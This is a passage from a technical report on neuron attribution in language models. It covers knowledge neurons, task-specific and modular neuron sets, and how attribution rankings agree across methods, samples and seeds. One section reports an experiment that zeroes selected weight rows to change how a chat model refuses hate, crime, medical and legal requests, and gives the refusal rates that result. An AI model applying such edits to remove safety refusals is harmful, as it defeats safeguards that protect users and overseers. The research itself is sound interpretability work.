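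Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, citing work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. The cause makes little difference to someone ablating neurons, but it affects the remedy. In the rotated example, two new axes would give each feature its own unit. With superposition, there are more features than there can be axes at right angles, which is why sparse autoencoders have more units than the layer has neurons.

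### The case of knowledge neurons

The best-known dispute over whether high-scoring neurons have their claimed function is about knowledge neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai and colleagues searched BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, for neurons that express facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin".

They scored each neuron with the IG-activations formula, using a zero baseline, 20 steps and the probability of the right answer as the target. BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons and the search took only 13.3 seconds per fact, so the code must have changed many neurons' activations at once, as Arora and colleagues' code did.

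Their selection rule had two steps:

1. For each prompt, keep every neuron that scores more than 0.2 times the highest score.
2. Across differently worded prompts for the same fact, keep the neurons that pass the first step on more than 70% of them.

The second step was meant to discard neurons that handle the grammar or vocabulary of one particular wording. For each relation, such as "capital of", Dai and colleagues then raised or lowered the 70% threshold in steps of 5 points until facts had between two and five neurons on average. They therefore chose the small number of neurons per fact rather than discovering it.

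However they are worded, the prompts about Ireland's capital all have a blank to fill, and the answer must be a proper noun and a capital. A neuron that helps with any of these requirements can pass the filter. Dai and colleagues later checked for overlap and found that the average fact had 4.13 neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. This is good evidence that the sets differ between relations, but it also suggests that nearly a third of a typical set belongs to the relation more than to the fact. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average.

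In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same scores and selection rule to grammar. In English, "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, while "these" and "those" go with plural ones. The researchers took 283 pairs, each made up of one of these words and a noun, put each pair into 1,000 sentences, and searched BERT for the neurons responsible for this agreement.

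One neuron appeared for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another appeared for every pair with "these" or "those". Neither appeared for the opposite grammatical number. By the original standard, BERT has knowledge neurons for singular and plural. The sets of neurons for grammar were also about as small as those for facts and lay in the same upper layers.

Zeroing the plural neuron made words such as "several" and "various" less likely, as expected. It also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can describe a noun that isn't plural, as in "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar. Editing the selected neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and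 colleagues think MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which they do not consider knowledge.

The 5.2% is weaker evidence than it seems, since a neuron can contribute a lot to an answer without being able to reverse it alone. Niu and colleagues suggest that facts and grammar share a mechanism because they found similar numbers of neurons in similar layers for both, but they did not show that these are the same neurons. The stronger objection is that the selection rule adjusts its threshold until a few neurons remain. It will therefore select a few neurons for nearly any task, so finding them cannot show what kind of information they hold.

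*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that some of the same neurons score highly for different facts. It runs the attribution on each of 20 prompts in a layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons rank in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers are as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards function words, such as "the", and that attention supplies the facts.

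That result is surprising because these neurons are supposed to support the answer. Removing a neuron with a positive score should lower the target, so either the ranking included neurons with large negative scores or the 20 neurons interact strongly. The test also used the top 20 neurons for single prompts, while the original rule would have filtered them across several wordings. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating single-prompt scores as signs of stored facts than against the filtered sets. The original score is still used, for example in *GKnow* (2026), a study of how gender bias and factual gender are entangled in language models.

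*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found an even clearer mismatch between importance and content without using gradients. The experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, and ten multiple-choice questions about capitals. It selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects were nearly the same when the questions were reworded.

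Replacing these neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals changed nothing, even though the neurons meet the usual standards for being classed as neurons for recalling capitals. The activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 and a typical size of 2.53. The model's answers depend on these neurons being active, but nothing suggests that they carry information about which capital is right. They could support the multiple-choice format, or something even more general.

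### Six tasks in five small models

A researcher can test whether selected neurons belong to one task by repeating the selection for several unrelated tasks and ablating each set of neurons on every task. Li and Subramani did this for two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science questions. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

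They used two attribution methods, RelP and EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). For EAP-IG, they used the IG-inputs formula described earlier with five steps. The target was the log probability of the right answer. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the top 10% of units, and a task's set contained the units selected in at least half of its examples. They then zeroed each set and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

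The table gives their measures of necessity, specificity (the gap between the effects of ablating a task's own set and ablating other tasks' sets), and consistency (reuse across examples).

| | Specificity gap (points) | Median reuse | Mean necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% | 0.50 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% | 0.56 |
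| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% | 0.11 |

Measuring necessity alone would have been misleading. Under EAP-IG, the sets of heads and blocks were slightly more necessary than the sets of neurons, but ablating the heads or blocks selected for another task did almost the same damage as ablating those selected for the task itself.

Much of this follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains about 24. On a typical addition example, 23.7 of the units EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks, and the whole model has only 26. When almost every block is selected for every example, high reuse and similar sets across tasks are almost inevitable. Ablating a block also removes all 9,216 of its neurons, whatever they do.

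Neurons separated the tasks much better, but not completely. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55 to 72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26 to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. This resembles the first example above, where each task depends partly on its own neurons and partly on shared ones, although some of the damage may just come from zeroing many neurons.

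When Li and Subramani repeated the ablations with mean activations instead of zeros, the specificity gaps for neurons rose to 36.1 and 30.7 points, so the result does not depend on zeroing.

The low reuse limits what the specificity gap can show. In Gemma 2 2B, the selection for a single example contains about 24,000 neurons, while a task's set contains 2,242 on average. If the selections were random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples, so the recurring neurons are not there by chance. But the ablations test only these neurons. Most of the neurons that score high on a given example never enter the task's set, so whether they are specific to the task remains untested.

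### What recurs may be the template

The neuron set for indirect object identification was the exception, because ablating it left accuracy on the task unchanged even though every model got all the examples right beforehand. Ablating the Boolean logic set also had little effect, but that is less surprising because most models scored not far above the 50% they would get by guessing.

An experiment by Li and Subramani suggests an explanation. They studied sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B instead of neurons. Accuracy on indirect object identification again stayed at 100% when they zeroed the 256 latents that recurred across examples. But zeroing the top 10% of latents for each example lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 100,000 times less likely.

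Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the right name change from example to example. Keeping only the recurring latents had therefore discarded the function they were looking for. The filter for knowledge neurons carries the same risk, because it is also based on the assumption that the neurons that remain when the prompt changes are the ones that matter.

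The autoencoders otherwise improved only slightly on neurons. Average reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. However, the latents achieved these results with sets about a tenth of the size.

If superposition were the main reason that different neurons are selected for different examples, autoencoder features, which are designed to undo it, should recur much more often than neurons. They did not, which is weak evidence that something else is responsible, such as different examples needing different computations. This evidence comes from one model, and in one layer the autoencoders left 53% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

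The two attribution methods also selected largely different neurons for the same task. Li and Subramani compared the sets with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units in both sets by the number in at least one of them, and it averaged 0.16 for neurons. At that value, two sets of equal size share about 28% of their members. Yet the sets from both methods were about equally specific and necessary. Passing the tests for specificity and necessity therefore does not show that a set contains *the* neurons for a task, since a mostly different set can pass them too.

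For heads and blocks, the index between the two methods' sets was 0.23. The index between EAP-IG's sets for two different tasks was 0.56, so changing the method altered the selection more than changing the task did.

### Modular neuron sets across 46 tasks

In August 2026, Han and colleagues reached the more favourable conclusion that language models have a modular organisation similar to that of the human brain. They had divided their 46 tasks into domains that depend on different brain networks. Their design differs from that of the previous study in almost every respect.

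| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with 2 to 4 billion parameters | Six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Target | Log probability of the right answer | Difference between the logits of two answers |
| Tokens scored | All, added up | Last token of the prompt |
| Selection | Top 10% per example, then those in at least half the examples | Top 0.1% after adding up scores over all examples |
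| Main replacement value | Zero | Activation on the paired prompt |
| Main comparison | A task's own set against other tasks' sets | Sets from the same domain against sets from other domains |

Pairs of tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs in different domains. The difference appeared in all six models. When Han and colleagues used an algorithm to group the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

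An index of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their selected neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

In their ablations, Han and colleagues always selected neurons on one task and measured accuracy on a different one, which is a good way to find out whether neurons serve a whole domain. But if neurons selected for addition also matter for logic and computer code, they are not specific to addition. The study is therefore evidence for specialisation by domain and against specialisation by task. Li and Subramani's results are consistent with this, because the only two tasks whose neuron sets overlapped much were the two sets of science questions.

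Han and colleagues also summed the scores across examples before selecting neurons, so their sets could include neurons that matter greatly on a few examples and not at all on the rest. High overlap between the sets for two tasks does not show that the same neurons matter on every example of either task.

### Controls for the modularity result

Some controls support the main finding but show a smaller effect. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Specialisation is therefore concentrated in the highest-scoring neurons, although larger sets would overlap more in any case.

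The accuracy loss depended heavily on the replacement value. The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's loss, in percentage points, when Han and colleagues ablated neurons selected on another task in the same domain.

| Domain | Value from paired prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

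The paired prompt has a different right answer, so its activations push the model towards a wrong one. Much of the damage in the main experiment probably comes from this push rather than from losing the neurons' normal contribution. Still, ablation did more damage within domains than between them for all three replacement values.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Across the six models, neurons selected on social tasks lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9% and on tasks in other domains by 2.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

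Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap even if the model performs no common computation. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by their neurons. Neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for prompt similarity. The remaining effect was smallest when they used sentence embeddings, the measure that best captures meaning, so similar content may explain part of the overlap.

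Han and colleagues also ran the procedure on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. They infer that modular organisation depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. This is plausible, but GPT-2 Small is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models, so its size could also explain the difference.

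### Other tests of neuron separability

In an earlier paper, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that most neurons specialise mainly in one function, and that groups of neurons with similar functions stabilise early in training.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, selected neurons without gradients. They compared each neuron's average absolute activation on one kind of text with its average on general text, and chose neurons with an extreme ratio between the two. Doubling all the values for one kind of text would not change a ranking by ratio, but it could change a ranking by difference. However, a neuron with a tiny activation on one kind of text and almost none on the other gets a very high ratio. The printed formula has the general-text average in the numerator, which would select the wrong neurons,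 but this is presumably a misprint.

In Mistral 7B, researchers removed enough neurons to lower next-word accuracy on one kind of text by about 20%, then tested the model on other kinds. Removing the neurons selected for medical research papers lowered accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65% of its original level and left accuracy on many unrelated subjects almost unchanged. Other removals were much less selective. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, while removing the neurons selected for those proceedings lowered it only to 78%.

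*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) instead tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another, using formal tasks, such as grammar, and functional tasks, such as reasoning. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, the median score was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task was tested on another, and 0.14 when both tasks were functional. Between a formal and a functional task, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit. This difference is in the same direction as Han and colleagues' results, but even circuits for tasks of the same kind could hardly replace each other.

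Pochinkov and colleagues also ran a control that would benefit the other studies of modularity. They selected neurons in untrained copies of their models, with random weights. The pattern of overlap between different kinds of text still correlated with the pattern in the trained models, although training changed it considerably and often increased the overlap between related kinds of text. Similar inputs activate similar neurons even in an untrained network, so some overlap between neuron sets reflects the text and not what the model has learned to do with it. The control tested activations, and gradient scores on paired prompts may be less affected because activity that is the same on both prompts cancels. Han and colleagues cannot rule out this effect with GPT-2 Small, because it is a trained model that had already learned a great deal about language.

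## How far scores agree across methods, samples and training runs

Overlap between the neurons selected for two tasks can show what the tasks have in common. If the task stays the same and something else changes, overlap instead measures how much the selection depends on the researcher's procedure. A researcher can repeat an attribution in four ways:

- Running the same computation again on the same prompts should reproduce every score apart from rounding. Larger differences come from random sampling inside the method or from the software.
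- Scoring a new sample of prompts shows whether the selected neurons belong to the task or only to the original prompts.
- Applying another attribution method to the same prompts shows how much the selection depends on the formula.
- Retraining the network from another random seed, which changes its starting weights, shows whether a finding holds for this kind of model or for one trained copy.

A behavior may not reappear when the same computation is rerun in different software. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 4 models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for long lists, such as all 88 constellations. Two of the generations that looped in one software package did not loop in the package that computed the gradients, so the gradients could not be used to explain those loops.

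Methods that learn their scores also add randomness from training. *Matryoshka attribution* reports results from three training seeds for 12 combinations of task and model. Circuit quality barely changed on average (2.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04), but for Llama on the harder science questions, the main seed scored 2.99 while the three seeds averaged 2.50. Runs with similar circuit quality may still give high scores to different units.

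### Three measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between neuron i's two ranks, and there are n neurons without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

The Jaccard index, used in the previous section, and the Dice coefficient compare only the selected sets. Dice divides twice the number of shared neurons by the sum of the two set sizes, so for sets of equal size it is the fraction of each set that also appears in the other. If two sets of 100 share 50 neurons, Jaccard is 50/150 = 0.33 and Dice is 0.5. The two are related by Dice = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index.

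Spearman correlation is a poor measure of whether two methods agree on the top-ranked neurons. Suppose two methods rank 1,000 neurons identically, except that the neurons in places 1 to 10 under one method are in places 101 to 110 under the other, and vice versa. Twenty neurons have moved by 100 places each, so the squared differences add up to 200,000 and ρ is 0.9988, even though the two top tens have no neuron in common. Conversely, if the methods agree on the top ten and order the other 990 at random, ρ averages only 0.03.

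Overlap also has to be compared with chance. Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of all neurons have an expected Dice coefficient of about p and an expected Jaccard index of about p/(2 − p). The expected Jaccard index is therefore about 0.18 for the top 30% of neurons and 0.005 for the top 1%.

Two sets of units can overlap far more than chance predicts and still have few units in common. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) used probing, which looks for units whose activations predict a label, to find units that distinguish human text from the output of particular language models. The sets for two of these models shared only 12 units, about a fifth of each set, although their Jaccard index of 0.12 was 40 times chance.

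### New prompts and resampled data

Agreement is lowest between single generations. Lazaridis and colleagues scored neurons by gradient times activation, with the log probability of the repeated token as the target, and compared looping generations that started from the same prompt. In Gemma 4 E4B, the Spearman correlation between neuron rankings averaged 0.056 and the overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 0.097. In the 31B model, the figures were 0.122 and 0.205.

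Much of this disagreement may be real variation rather than error. Two generations can loop on different words at different points in a list, and the target then changes with the text. Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to propose candidates, then edited the candidates' weights and counted loops in complete generations. Across four models, the chosen edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 out of 384 generations on new prompts and seeds. An unstable ranking can evidently still produce useful candidates if a more reliable test is used to choose among them.

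Averaging scores over many prompts should give steadier rankings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much scores for connections between attention heads and MLP blocks vary between prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the effects found by exact activation patching had a standard deviation often close to half the mean. For edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to the existing variation.

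Averaging can give a usable score even when scores vary between prompts. If a connection's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves a typical error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to recognise a connection with twice the score needed for selection, but not to choose between connections within a few percent of the cut-off. The researcher still has to include some of these and exclude others, so small errors in scores produce large differences between the selected sets.

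To measure these differences, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew 100 datasets, each the same size as the original, by sampling the original examples with replacement, and ran integrated gradients on each. On average, a dataset resampled this way contains about 63% of the original examples. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead.

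They suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust to rewording than to resampling. However, they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, so the two averages cover different tasks.

Neurons seem to be less stable than larger components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeated sequences, ran its circuit search with five random seeds. In the model ESM-3, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one of the five circuits, and 3,394 of them (36%) appeared in at least four. In ESM-C, the corresponding figure was 3,510 of 19,233 (18%). Attention heads and MLP blocks were much more consistent across seeds.

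The paper attributes the inconsistency to neurons that matter only for particular examples and to a rule that kept a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer. The neurons that did recur were mostly important, since 80 to 84% of them were also among those with the highest absolute scores.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Making this a reporting requirement would expose many fragile results, but it would be a very poor test of whether the right units were found.

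### Stable rankings of the wrong rows

Eswar and colleagues tested whether stable rankings are also accurate. Their units are rows of weight matrices rather than neurons in this report's sense. They ranked all the rows in five models of 1 to 12 billion parameters by seven methods:

- a random order
- the average size of the row's weights
- Wanda, which multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input
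- the row's mean absolute output, which they call mean activation
- LRP
- integrated gradients with 16 steps and a zero baseline
- a consensus ranking that averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients

They then zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest and measured perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The smallest model has a perplexity of 16.5 when intact, while guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

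Stability was measured by comparing each ranking based on eight text samples with the one based on 128. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Ranking method | Spearman, 8 vs 128 samples | Jaccard at 30% | Perplexity without lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without highest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
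| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830 | 8.32 million |

A method can rank rows consistently without identifying the ones the model needs. Mean activation would easily pass the proposed 0.8 stability threshold, yet deleting the rows it ranks lowest leaves a model that does worse than uniform guessing. Integrated gradients would narrowly fail the threshold, but deleting its lowest-ranked rows is over a thousand times less harmful, as measured by perplexity. Ranking rows by weight size uses no text, so it is perfectly stable across text samples, but deleting its lowest-ranked rows gives a perplexity of 1.05 million, compared with 762,286 for random deletion.

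A row with large outputs on eight passages usually has large outputs on 128, so mean activation can be estimated from a few passages. But mean activation does not measure how much later layers depend on the row, and using more passages would make the estimate more precise without changing that.

Attribution's advantage held in all five models. Perplexity after deleting the lowest-ranked 30% was between 66 and 993 for the three attribution rankings and at least 48,000 for the other four rankings. All of these deletions damaged the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67% to 39% with the consensus ranking and to 29% with LRP, no better than the 32% after random deletion.

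The results for the highest-ranked rows are harder to interpret. Eswar and colleagues define the validity gap as the perplexity after deleting the highest-ranked rows minus the perplexity after deleting the lowest-ranked ones. LRP has the largest gap on Llama 3.1 8B, but once a model does worse than uniform guessing, it is unclear what a further increase in perplexity from one million to eight million means. Random rankings should have a gap near zero, but their gap was −5.1 million on Qwen3-8B and about −3 billion on Gemma 3 12B.

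### What the layer controls reveal

An attribution method could do well just by choosing the right layers. To check this, Eswar and colleagues kept the number of deleted rows in each layer but chose the rows at random. When the number per layer matched integrated gradients' selection, deleting random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows integrated gradients had chosen, so it mattered a great deal which rows were deleted.

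Deleting random rows with LRP's distribution across layers gave a perplexity of 459, while deleting the rows LRP chose gave 830. In this model, LRP's advantage over fully random deletion seems to come entirely from its choice of layers, and its choice of rows within layers made the result worse. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls only with the consensus ranking's 66.1, which hides this difference between the methods.

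The consensus ranking averages each neuron's ranks from integrated gradients and LRP. Shuffling the integrated gradients ranks before averaging gave a perplexity of 119, which is worse than the real consensus but far better than LRP alone. Much of the improvement over LRP therefore did not require the two methods to agree.

They also tried deleting only the rows that both methods ranked in the lowest 30%, which gave a perplexity of 10.7. Deleting rows selected by LRP but not by integrated gradients gave 28.0, also better than the consensus. They conclude that disagreement between methods carries useful information. However, both filters leave fewer rows to delete than the original selections unless the cut-off is loosened, and deleting fewer rows does less damage.

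### Why two methods agree on general importance but not on refusal

The attribution methods agreed fairly well on general importance. At 30%, the average Jaccard index between LRP, integrated gradients and the consensus ranking was 0.63 to 0.68. The agreement between LRP and integrated gradients alone is probably lower, because the consensus ranking is partly based on those two methods.

Eswar and colleagues found that LRP and integrated gradients hardly agreed on which rows to remove to make a chat model refuse harmful requests. The attribution target was the model's preference for opening its reply with words of refusal rather than compliance. They scored each row by how much it promoted compliance on harmful prompts, subtracted its score on matched harmless prompts, and penalised rows that matter for ordinary text. The top 1% of rows under the two methods had a Jaccard index of only 0.03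 to 0.06 in all four models tested.

The paper describes this as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, but the correct figure is 6 to 11. The lower figure comes from reading a Jaccard index as a Dice coefficient.

Set size explains part of the contrast, because larger selections overlap more by chance. A Jaccard index of 0.65 at 30% is under four times the chance level, while the 0.03 to 0.06 for refusal at 1% is 6 to 12 times chance. Relative to chance, the methods agreed more about refusal, even though nearly all the rows they selected differed.

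Another part of the disagreement probably comes from subtracting each row's score on harmless prompts from its score on harmful ones, a step that measuring general importance doesn't involve. Suppose one method gives a row 10.0 on harmful prompts and 9.8 on harmless ones, while another gives it 9.8 and 10.1. The two methods' scores differ by only about 3% or less on each set of prompts, but the differences are +0.2 and −0.3, so the row looks specific to harmful prompts under one method and to harmless prompts under the other.

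Yet the different sets had similar effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or the consensus ranking raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation instead reduced refusal of hate prompts from 49% to 12%.

Here LRP's choice of rows within layers clearly mattered. The table compares its rows with random rows from the same layers.

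| Type of harmful request | Rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP's rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

Each LRP result is the best of 36 settings, whereas the random rows were tested only at the setting that suited LRP. Neighbouring settings came within about 10 to 20 percentage points of the best, so choosing the best setting cannot explain the whole gap between LRP and random rows. The edits also did wider damage. On a harder set of harmless prompts, refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and zeroing around 10% of rows for medical or legal requests reduced accuracy on maths problems to about zero.

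Neither integrated gradients nor LRP was consistently better. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, and the methods split the comparisons evenly on the two 8B models. The choice of method affected which neurons were selected more than the type of request did. In Qwen3-8B, the sets of neurons LRP selected for hate and crime requests had a Jaccard index of 0.445, many times the overlap between the LRP and integrated gradients sets for the same type of request. Li and Subramani found the same pattern for whole heads and blocks.

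### Studies with high agreement

Two methods can also select nearly the same neurons. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B with prompts such as "The guard near the doctors". They averaged scores over 400 sentence pairs. RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

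They also compared two versions of RelP. One lets the gradient flow through later MLP blocks, so a neuron gets credit for its effects through later neurons. The other stops the gradient there. The versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024. How similar two rankings look can therefore depend on where the researcher cuts the list.

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial agreement across datasets. Its method, integrated policy gradients, explains whether a model's complete chain of reasoning leads to a good answer, whereas most methods explain the next token. It weights the gradient of each generated token by how much better or worse the whole answer was than other sampled answers, then averages along a path from a zero baseline. The units selected on four sets of maths and science problems overlapped, with Dice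 coefficients of 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random sets.

The table converts the results to the share of each set found in the other, treating the sets as equal in size.

| Comparison | Units | Set size | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP and integrated gradients, verb agreement | Neurons | 50 | 88% |
| Two versions of RelP, verb agreement | Neurons | 50 | 84% |
| The same two versions | Neurons | 1,024 | 35% |
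| Attribution rankings, general importance | Weight rows | 30% | 77–81% |
| LRP and integrated gradients, refusal | Weight rows | 1% | 6–11% |
| Policy gradients on different datasets | Residual-stream coordinates | About 10%, judging by the random sets | 50–69% |
| Generations from one prompt, repetition | Neurons | 100 | 10% and 21% |

Verb agreement is a favourable task for comparing formulas because the sentences follow a template, the scores refer to known positions in it, and a few neurons have large effects. A moderate difference between formulas is unlikely to push those neurons out of the top 50. Scores further down the list are closer together, so small differences can reorder hundreds of neurons. The looping generations have none of these advantages, since each ranking comes from a single text.

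The overlap between datasets in the policy-gradient result may be partly due to scoring residual-stream coordinates instead of individual neurons. The same coordinate can matter on two datasets even if different neurons contribute to it each time. The zero baseline may also increase the overlap by favouring coordinates that are large on every dataset.

Li and colleagues have evidence that their scores match the effects of ablation better than other methods' scores do. They zeroed random groups of units while the model generated answers, and used the groups whose zeroing did the most damage as a reference set. In a small Qwen maths model, their method's overlap with this set was 0.31, compared with 0.09 for integrated gradients, 0.08 for a version of LRP and 0.06 for random selection.

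The comparison favours their method, because both the method and the reference set depend on whether the final answer is correct. Integrated gradients and LRP instead scored units by their contribution to the log probability of answer tokens in a fixed text. A damaging group may also contain many irrelevant units, so even perfect scores for individual units might not match the reference set closely.

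High agreement between gradient methods does not independently confirm their results, because two methods that both take the gradient through a saturated part of the network can miss the same neuron.

### Networks trained from different seeds

Counting the neuron indices that two sets of results share is not meaningful when the networks were trained separately. An MLP block sums the outputs of its neurons, so swapping neurons 5 and 900, along with their weights, does not change the model's output. A similar neuron therefore need not have the same index in a network trained from another seed. Researchers have to match neurons by what they do or compare properties that do not depend on numbering.

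Yao and colleagues studied ten copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. For each copy, they counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject noun were needed to pass two tests. Replacing those neurons' activations with their means had to remove at least half of the preference for the right verb, and inserting their activations from the paired sentence had to shift the preference at least halfway towards the other verb.

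At the end of training, eight copies needed between 6 and 58 neurons. The other two, which had sudden setbacks during training, needed 30 and 255. The attention head that did most to carry the subject's number to the verb was in the last third of the network in every copy, but its score on the weaker of the two tests ranged from 32% to 88%. The claim that "a handful of neurons handle agreement" can therefore be true of one copy and false of another with the same architecture.

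Separately trained models may also differ in the behaviour being explained. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models' predictions diverge during training, and that smaller models' predictions never fully converge again. Predictions converge more reliably for frequent words and function words, so the choice between "is" and "are" should be one of the easier cases to compare.

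Neurons can be matched by index within a single training run. Late in the eight regular runs, nearly all the neurons in the smaller of two successive sets were also in the larger one. In the two runs with setbacks, the sets barely overlapped. One run needed 12 neurons before its setback and 30 at the end of training, with none in common. In the other, the sets of 35 and 255 neurons shared only one.

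Yao and colleagues report that the setback in the run with no neurons in common did not affect verb agreement. The model still chose the right verbs with an entirely different set of top-ranked neurons.

### When disagreement is an error

Patching can resolve some disagreements between methods. For a given prompt, target and replacement value, patching a neuron has exactly one effect, so if two methods estimate this effect differently, at least one is wrong. Comparing their estimates with the measured effect shows which. Disagreement caused by having too few prompts should shrink as the sample grows.

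Other disagreements arise because the methods estimate different things, such as a neuron's individual effect and its share of a joint change, so both results can be correct. A third possibility is that several sets of neurons meet the same standard equally well, so no amount of data would identify one as the best.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that many circuits within one network can each produce the correct answers, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers tested every possible circuit by removing all the neurons and connections outside it. Eighty-five circuits still gave the right answer every time, and each had an average of 536 possible interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

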